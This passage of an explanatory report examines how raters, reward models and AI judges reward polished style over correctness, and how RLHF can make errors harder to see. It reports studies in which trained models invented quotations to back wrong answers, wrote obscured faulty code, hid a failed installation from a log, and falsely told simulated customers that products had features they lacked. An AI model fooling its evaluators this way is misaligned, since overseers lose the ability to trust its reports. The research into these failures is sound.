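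For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. An answer with a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation, on the researchers' normalised scale, would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise similar answer.

These votes show which answers users liked, and Miroyan and colleagues note that their results are correlations. An answer that makes more claims will tend to have more citations of every kind, so users may have been voting for the content rather than the citations. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, and a user who already knew the claim was true had no reason to mind a poor source.

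Two experiments varied the citations in AI answers, but they measured trust rather than whether people spotted errors. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), links and citations raised trust in AI search results among a representative sample of Americans, even when the links were wrong or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were chosen at random.

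Ding's participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations. That may be because they found that the sources were irrelevant, but people who already doubted an answer were probably also more likely to check its citations.

Trust is an imperfect measure of whether people miss errors. In the experiment on moral explanations, Park and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between trust and reporting an error. Some of that correlation must come from people losing trust after they noticed a mistake, so a citation could raise trust in an answer without making anyone less likely to spot its errors.

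In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) tested sensitivity to errors more directly. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to ten questions and showed each with or without a source. One wrong answer recommended a trip to Spain's Penedès region for its Malbec, which the region does not produce. Its source was a real page about wine tours there. The 96 crowdworkers each saw one version of every answer and rated how factually correct it was. They could open the sources.

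Including a source did not significantly affect these ratings (p = 0.66) or the workers' confidence that the answer was accurate (p = 0.76). It also did not significantly change the difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers (p = 0.27), the result most relevant to whether sources hide errors.

The workers were poor at judging correctness with or without a source, even though the researchers meant the errors to be easy to detect. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users cannot recognise factual errors, but they also report a significant effect of true correctness on rated correctness (p = 0.014), so the workers may have had a slight ability to do so.

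If people rarely notice errors even without a source, a misleading source can't reduce detection by much. Incorrect answers also came only with invalid sources and correct answers only with valid ones, so a worker who opened the link could have found a clue about whether the answer was correct. A stronger test would attach equally irrelevant sources to true and false claims, and use raters who can catch a fair share of the errors without sources.

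## Do reward models and AI judges inherit these preferences?

Reward models and AI judges mostly favour the styles that raters like, often more consistently than the raters do. They score hedged answers lower even when those answers are correct, and many favour bold text and lists. The pattern is less clear for length, because some newer reward models mark down long answers that are correct.

### How a slight preference becomes a rule

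A reward model learns from answers and raters' votes, without being told which answers are correct. It can easily detect bold text but may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong date. Because training reinforces any feature that helps predict the votes, the model learns to give higher scores to a style that raters choose slightly more often.

The invented raters from earlier notice 40% of errors and otherwise choose the attractive style 60% of the time. Suppose both answers are correct in 80% of pairs, only the attractive one is wrong in 10%, and only the plain one is wrong in the other 10%. The attractive answer then wins 59% of all comparisons. A reward model that has no way to separate true claims from false ones can learn only this average, so it scores every attractive answer about 0.37 points higher than the plain one. When only the attractive answer is wrong, the raters reject it 64% of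 the time, but this reward model always ranks it first.

Real reward models do better than this because they can detect some errors. But the example shows why a reward model can be more consistent than any one rater. Raters differ in taste and attention, and training largely averages out these differences. The model learns the tendencies that raters share and applies them to every answer.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has figures that illustrate this. The researchers counted formatting features in 700,000 preference pairs from a mixture of sources, then tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on that dataset. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed it, and checked which version scored higher. The first column below comes from their counts.

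| Feature | Answers with the feature that won their comparison | Matched pairs in which FsfairX scored the version with the feature higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15% |

For all six features, the reward model favoured the same style as the labels, but more often. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the labelled answers also differed in content. The second column also doesn't show the size of the score differences. A tiny bonus for bold text would produce a figure near 100% if the model applied it every time.

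A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without any bold text or lists, then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one used bold. Adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The same amount of list data raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The bias was easy to create here because no other pair in the data trained the model to score bold text or lists lower. In ordinary preference data, many votes would favor answers without them.

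### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

Matched pairs show what a reward model favours when the content is the same. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested in *RM-Bench* what reward models favour when style and correctness conflict. They collected correct and incorrect answers to questions in chat, maths, code and safety. For the chat questions, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. They then produced each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

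A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher than the wrong one. In easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a sentence that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". When the wrong sentence also had a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", it scored 4.66.

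Of nearly 40 reward models, the one with the best overall score passed 89.0% of the easy comparisons, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones, where guessing would pass 50%. So it could often tell right from wrong, but it did no better than guessing when the wrong answer was more polished. In hard maths comparisons, it passed only 28.4%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the top 20 models, did better on the hard comparisons (69.4%) than on the easy ones (57.5%).

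The hard comparisons don't isolate the effect of style. GPT-4o wrote the short answers by summarising the long ones, and in the chat questions it cut them from about 400 tokens to 40. A reward model might therefore favour the long wrong answer because it contains more useful information. The hard score also can't show whether formatting makes errors harder for a reward model to detect or adds enough reward to outweigh them. A better test would compare the model's accuracy on pairs of plain answers with its accuracy on pairs of Markdown answers, but the normal score averages these together.

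RM-Bench avoids a problem with RewardBench, an older test. In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct answer often puts its result in a box while the wrong one puts it after the heading "Answer", so a model could pass by recognising the layout. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that models now score close to the maximum on RewardBench. Researchers were still using RM-Bench in late 2026, for example in *Patterning in Practice* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (both 2026).

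The 2024 scores are out of date, but fixing the problem still involves a trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing length corrections raised scores on the hard comparisons but lowered them on the easy ones. Some loss on the easy comparisons is unavoidable, since a model that favours long answers gets some of them right only because the better answer is longer.

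### Hedged answers lose points

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of reward models. It covers five models: three from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model. One of the Skywork models led a major leaderboard at the time.

To test hedging, the researchers took questions with known answers in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They worded each answer either directly ("The answer is ...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the answers in this order:

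correct ≥ correct with a hedge ≥ incorrect with a hedge ≥ incorrect.

In this order, hedging moves a correct answer down slightly, but never below a wrong one, and moves a wrong answer up. The table shows how far the models departed from this order. The last column is the average over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Wrong answers that score higher with a hedge than without |
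|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 34% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 13% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 5% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, where accuracy is how often the correct answer outscores an unhedged wrong one. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The main exception was AllenAI's model on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the unhedged version 63% of the time.

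A reward model can't be expected to reward a hedge on a wrong answer if it can't identify the error, but Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it favoured the direct version of a correct answer at least 98% of the time, whether or not it had ranked that answer above the wrong one. Human raters were much less one-sided, choosing about 47% of the hedged texts in the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. This comparison is limited because the five reward models were trained on other data and the hedge used in the MMLU test was unusually explicit.

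### When a correction for length goes too far

Cai, Zhu and colleagues found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models consistently score longer answers higher (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*). Developers have tried to remove this bias, and Fein and colleagues tested whether they had overcorrected. For each of a set of school maths problems, they generated a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had a language model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Padding should not change how often the correct solution scores higher than the incorrect one.

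| Reward model | Correct solution wins when concise | Correct solution wins when padded | Padded, after the researchers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, and seemed accurate only when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models had the opposite problem and more often chose a concise wrong solution over a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The padding may also have lowered the quality of the padded solutions, because a small model wrote it.

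Across a broad benchmark of other prompts, all four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward. The longer answers may have been better there. A developer who tests only one kind of question could conclude that a reward model favours length when it penalises length on other kinds.

### Removing a direction from the model

The fix in the last column changes how the reward model computes its score. The model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, and its last step turns this vector into a score. To correct the bias against hedges, Fein and colleagues took the average vector of many hedged answers and subtracted the average vector of the same answers without the hedge. They scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result, p, is the direction in which a hedge typically moves an answer's vector.

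When a new answer with vector h arrives, the dot product p·h measures how far it lies along that direction. The researchers subtract that part before the model computes the score:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

α sets how much of the vector's component along p to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Suppose a hedge moves an answer's vector 2 units along p, and each unit lowers the score by 1.5 points. The hedged answer then scores 3 points less than the direct one. After subtraction with α = 1, both versions have the same vector and the same score. A real hedge also moves the vector in other directions, so the fix is only approximate.

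The method needs no retraining and worked well for hedges. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the method cut that drop to almost zero. After the change, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of correct MMLU answers 65% of the time when it had ranked the answer correctly and 34% when it had not. Its scores for hedges now depended partly on whether it could identify the correct answer, a link the blanket penalty had hidden.

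Removing a direction can also discard useful information, and the right amount to remove depends on the model. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label matched its accuracy. For Skywork-Llama-8B, completely removing the confidence directions cut this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

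The method used padded and concise solutions in the same way to correct for length bias. This brought the newer models' results for padded solutions closer to those for concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy remained around chance at both lengths, because removing a bias can't add knowledge a model lacks. The corrections barely changed average accuracy on the broad benchmark, which stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%.

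This treatment did not work well on two biases, the first of which is agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models had ranked correctly on their own, the models favoured agreement between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement made Skywork-Qwen-8B favour users' wrong answers less often on one set of questions (16% of the time instead of 37%). But it also made the model accept users' corrections less often when the model had been wrong (17% instead of 57%). The direction apparently represented agreement in general, so removing it reduced helpful agreement as well as harmful agreement.

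The other is a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues think this style is too entangled with an answer's content for one direction to capture.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalising length during training shortened a model's answers but made it more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Cai and colleagues instead add length instructions to some prompts and train the reward model to judge which prompt an answer fits better. This treats length as something the user asked for, and they report better judgements of quality with less length bias.

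### AI judges and Markdown

An AI judge is a general language model instructed to compare answers, so it could reason about the facts before deciding, but it may still favour certain formats. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. Two people also judged 30 of these pairs, so their choices can be compared directly with those of the AI judges.

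| Judge | Chose Markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Llama almost never preferred prose, because it usually called a tie when it didn't choose Markdown. Its Markdown figure still looks second closest to the human one, after GPT-4o's.

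The human figure comes from 60 verdicts by only two people, one of them Soumik, who excluded a third person for picking the first answer every time. The remaining two agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at 13 percentage points, and the gap for the Gemini models is too large to be explained by chance in these verdicts. But the margin doesn't account for how much other people's tastes would differ, so the study can't establish what raters in general prefer. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

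In Soumik's larger set of pairs, the preference for Markdown was strongest in technical and factual answers and weakest in creative writing. Preferences about length also varied between judges. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one.

AI judges penalise hedges too. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score confident and hedged versions of the same job-interview answers. The confident versions averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. An interviewer might reasonably want a candidate to sound sure, so the penalty may be smaller for factual questions.

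None of these comparisons involved errors, so they show only what the judges prefer. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether style leads judges to accept wrong answers. The researchers had a large model rewrite wrong answers to exploit suspected biases, such as a preference for novelty, while trying to keep the answers wrong. This raised the error rates of seven small judges by an average of 6.9 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only the biases that had raised a judge's error rate on the same test questions.

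### How much still depends on human raters?

By 2026, AI feedback had replaced human votes in many public preference datasets. GPT-4 labelled all of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with about 64,000 prompts, while other datasets mix human and AI labels. The leading laboratories disclose too little about their own data for anyone to quantify the change there, though according to Lambert's textbook they still value human preference data.

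The findings about missed errors apply directly to preference data labelled by people. For data labelled by AI judges, the findings about taste help show which biases to test for, but not how large they are. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally preferred bold text, lists and longer answers more strongly than people did, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The bias was weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately.

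The rates at which people miss errors don't apply to AI judges. Fatigue and per-task pay don't lead a judge model to skim, and it may know facts that a rater would have to look up. It can also miss errors that a person would catch. Measuring how well it spots errors requires planting them in answers written in several styles, as it does for people.

Human votes also affect which AI judges developers trust. Soumik measured his judges partly by how often they agreed with human votes on a standard set of comparisons, and the best judge agreed 71% of the time. As with reward models, this check favours a judge that repeats the raters' mistakes.

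## Does training on human ratings make errors harder to see?

Training on human ratings can make errors harder to see, but nobody has shown how often it does. In the main experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people approved many more wrong answers from models after RLHF than from the same models before it. A later review of the code found that, in one of the two tasks, the models rarely had enough information to answer correctly. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when training can make a model more persuasive but not more accurate, and it is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

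### How training selects hidden errors

Training on human ratings can make errors harder to see even if nobody intends it. For this to happen, the model's answers must vary in how noticeable their errors are, and the reward model must give higher scores to answers whose errors are less noticeable. The effect is worst when correctness is harder to improve than the appearance of correctness, because the model then gains reward mainly by looking right.

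Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes any trait of an answer more common. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose a share p of a model's answers have some trait, and each of them scores d points more than the rest. After training, the share is

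p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p).

If βd is 1, a trait that appeared in 20% of answers now appears in 40%, and one that appeared in 1% now appears in 2.7%. A trait that never appeared stays at zero, so the effect depends on variation among the answers. If scores vary among the answers with the trait, a few very high scores can matter more than the average when developers optimize strongly for the score.

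The researchers tested this on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward models scored agreement higher, and less likely on the rest. The experiment did not test whether people notice errors, but the theory applies to any trait that affects reward.

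The same reweighting can make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to see. In an invented example, raters approve correct answers and well-hidden errors equally often, and training makes both three times as likely relative to obvious errors.

| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong, with a hidden error | 25% | 30% |
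| Wrong, with an obvious error | 25% | 10% |

Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers that contain a hidden error rises from half to three quarters. If the model cannot answer a question correctly, training can only replace obvious errors with hidden ones.

Hard questions make this worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers a model that is right with probability α and a checker that passes every correct answer and a share ε of the wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are wrong is then

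(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the checker passes every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, 29% of the approved answers are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 88% are wrong. In the paper's data on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, the share of approved solutions that human reviewers found to be wrong rose from 28% to 35% and then 49% as it took more attempts to get an approved solution.

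### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Some errors stay hidden because the evaluator never sees the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in that case. It assumes that the evaluator knows what they want and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, but sees only part of what an AI did and must guess the rest. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects whatever behaviour looks best to this evaluator on average.

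In their small example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics chip for calculations. The evaluator reads only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message there, but the agent can add a command that suppresses it. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure.

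The table gives the value of each outcome when the evaluator thinks that such a log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure.

| What happened | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the drivers and stopped | 1 | −2 |
| Installed both | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better to the evaluator than an honest one. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability s that a quiet log hides a failure, and the penalty for hiding one is r, a hidden failure looks worth 1 − s(5 + r). This is better than the −4 for an honest failure whenever s is below 5/(5 + r). The penalty in the table is 1, so the honest agent gets better feedback only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a quiet log hides a failure.

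The general theorem follows from arithmetic. Let O be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates an AI's behaviour, and U the average amount by which they underrate it. The behaviour's apparent value is its true value plus O minus U. If RLHF replaces the truly best behaviour with one that only looks better, the true value falls while the apparent value rises, so O must rise, U must fall, or both.

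Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for when an AI looks better because the evaluator overrates it more, and "overjustification" for when an AI sacrifices real value so that the evaluator underrates it less. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

Making evaluators more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA is unlikely to install successfully, the agent should install only the drivers. But an evaluator who is too suspicious of logs that show no errors will reward the agent for attempting the CUDA installation with its output visible, because that shows the agent is not concealing a failure. Raters who distrust short answers might similarly encourage a model to pad its answers with signs of careful work.

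People who rate a chatbot's answers usually see the whole text, but not the facts it describes. The same argument applies if "what happened" includes whether the claims are true. The theorem shows which kinds of failure to expect, but not how large they will be with real raters.

### A test before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured the effect with people on two tasks. In one, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate people's arguments, then used RLHF with two different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena.

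In the other task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs. A program was correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They used two because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people, but the experiment still tested training on an imitation of human checking rather than on human ratings.

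The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programs. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. No one saw the same question twice.

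| Training reward | Change in share of answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but people approved far more of the wrong answers. The paper calls these mistaken approvals "false positives". The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer.

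The evaluators seem to have lost sensitivity, not just become more trusting. The table's other two columns give a rough estimate of how the number of correct answers they rejected changed. Approvals minus mistakes equals the correct answers they approved minus the correct answers they rejected, because the wrong answers they approved count in both columns and cancel out. Since correctness barely changed, a change in this difference mostly reflects a change in how many correct answers they rejected. For every 100 answers, evaluators rejected about one fewer correct answer after training with the general reward model, and about five more after training with the task-specific one. For programs, the number hardly changed. If evaluators had only become more trusting, they should have rejected clearly fewer correct answers in all three cases.

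Evaluators checked at least as carefully after training as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the results are not due to a few gullible people.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and people's misses rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the training method in general, caused most of the original effect.

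### Changes in content as well as style

RLHF changed the models' claims as well as their wording. The question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers even before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer about the funding of academic journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer.

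An evaluator could have caught an invented quotation by checking the passage for it. But most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators had three minutes.

The changes in the programs were closer to style. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, both of which a programmer could change without affecting what the code does. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its layout made the mistake easy to find. The program written after training passed only 26.8%, but it was hard to follow and passed every test the evaluator wrote.

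These results support the claim that training can make errors harder to see. They do not show how much of the effect came from style, because nobody compared the same errors in the old and new styles.

### Missing information in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and reran part of the training. They found that the question-answering model had little chance to learn to answer correctly because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, they estimated that 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the remaining text.

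The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but had little way to check whether it was true. In the rerun, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then fixed the version with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, had it give its reasons before its answer, and provided the story to both the model and the reward model. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model or repeat the human study.

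In one check that complicates this explanation, the critics kept the new model and the other changes but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. They had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises. Accuracy stayed near chance in this check but no longer fell as reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original pattern. Nor can we conclude from this check that the model had stopped becoming more misleading. Wen and colleagues had found that human evaluators missed more errors even though the model's accuracy barely changed, and only a test with human evaluators could show whether that was still happening.

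The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have led the model to write dense code, which could also explain why people found it hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model to test this.

The original authors replied that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They said they had left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. They maintained that the misleading effect of the training was unintentional, but accepted that others might define "unintentional" differently.

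The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, because raters often vote without reading the sources. The case is weaker than it sounds, though, because judges in the earlier research cited had other aids for checking an argument. The reply is less convincing about the model being trained, because a developer who wants accurate answers about a story has no reason to hide most of the story from the model.

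People did approve more wrong answers from these trained models, and the critics do not dispute this. Their critique undermines the claim that the same would happen under normal training. The question-answering experiment is best read as an extreme case in which it was almost impossible to make answers more correct but possible to make them more persuasive. The same may be true of ordinary models on questions beyond their knowledge, but the experiment cannot show how common that is.

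The effect may persist even with the repaired training. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of answers wrong, and nobody has tested whether people notice those errors more or less often than the errors it made before. Accuracy and the share of errors that people miss can both rise, as in the invented example.

### Evidence from later training experiments

*RLHS* partly addresses the objection that the models had no chance to be truthful. Its shopping assistant could always see a table of the products' features, while the customer, played by another language model, had to rely on what the assistant said. The customer chose a product and rated the service before learning how the purchase had turned out.

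When an assistant was trained with RLHF on simulated customers' ratings, their satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did. When the simulated customers learned the outcome before giving their rating, training increased both their satisfaction and the true value of their purchases. A model can therefore learn to mislead even when it has the correct information, if its raters don't have that information.

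*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating. In a shopping test, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This result doesn't show whether people noticed the problems.

There is broader evidence that training amplifies style itself. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which examines a writing habit in research papers, summarises earlier findings that preference training makes answers longer and that length accounts for much of the measured improvement. The comparison of Llama 2 with Cohere's model gave tentative evidence that training also makes answers more assertive. Neither finding shows that people miss more errors in the trained models' answers.

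No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well people spot errors in a model's answers before and after preference training, when the model had the information it needed. Such a test would need to show evaluators correct and wrong answers from each stage of training, both as originally written and in plain rewrites that make the same claims.

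## What does style-controlled grading correct, and what does it miss?

Style control adjusts a leaderboard for voters' preference for certain styles, such as long or heavily formatted answers. It can lower the score of a model that wins votes through presentation. It can't show whether voters missed errors, because it uses no information about which answers were correct. When two answers are equally polished, it makes no adjustment, even if the polish kept voters from noticing errors.

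### How Chatbot Arena separates style from the rest

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes on answers to their own prompts. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in *Does style matter?*, a post on the blog of LMSYS, which then ran the site. They wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested.

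The ordinary ranking comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is a row in a table with a column for each model. The row contains 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. Fitting this regression is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

Style control adds four columns, for the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each entry is the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

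(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, so the same 20 tokens count for much more between short answers. The researchers then rescale each feature to make the coefficients comparable. The full equation is

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + the sum of (coefficient × difference) over the four features.

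The log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)) in the Bradley-Terry formula. The new model scores estimate how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

The regression separates a model's quality from the length of its answers mainly by using the variation in length among that model's own answers. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual for that model, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. Style control then assumes that the model's usual length earns votes at the same rate, and removes the effect of those votes from its score.

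LMSYS reported these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length clearly had the largest effect. If two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answer was longer by one unit on the rescaled measure would win 56% of votes, while the same advantage in lists would win it 51%. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

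### Which models rose and fell

Five of the models in this table shared sixth place before the adjustment. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
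| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B, which the post also lists among the models that rose substantially, stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

Although length had the largest coefficient, controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length alone. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficients and how unusual its style is. When length is left out of the regression, the formatting coefficients also include some of its effect.

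### Llama 4 Maverick

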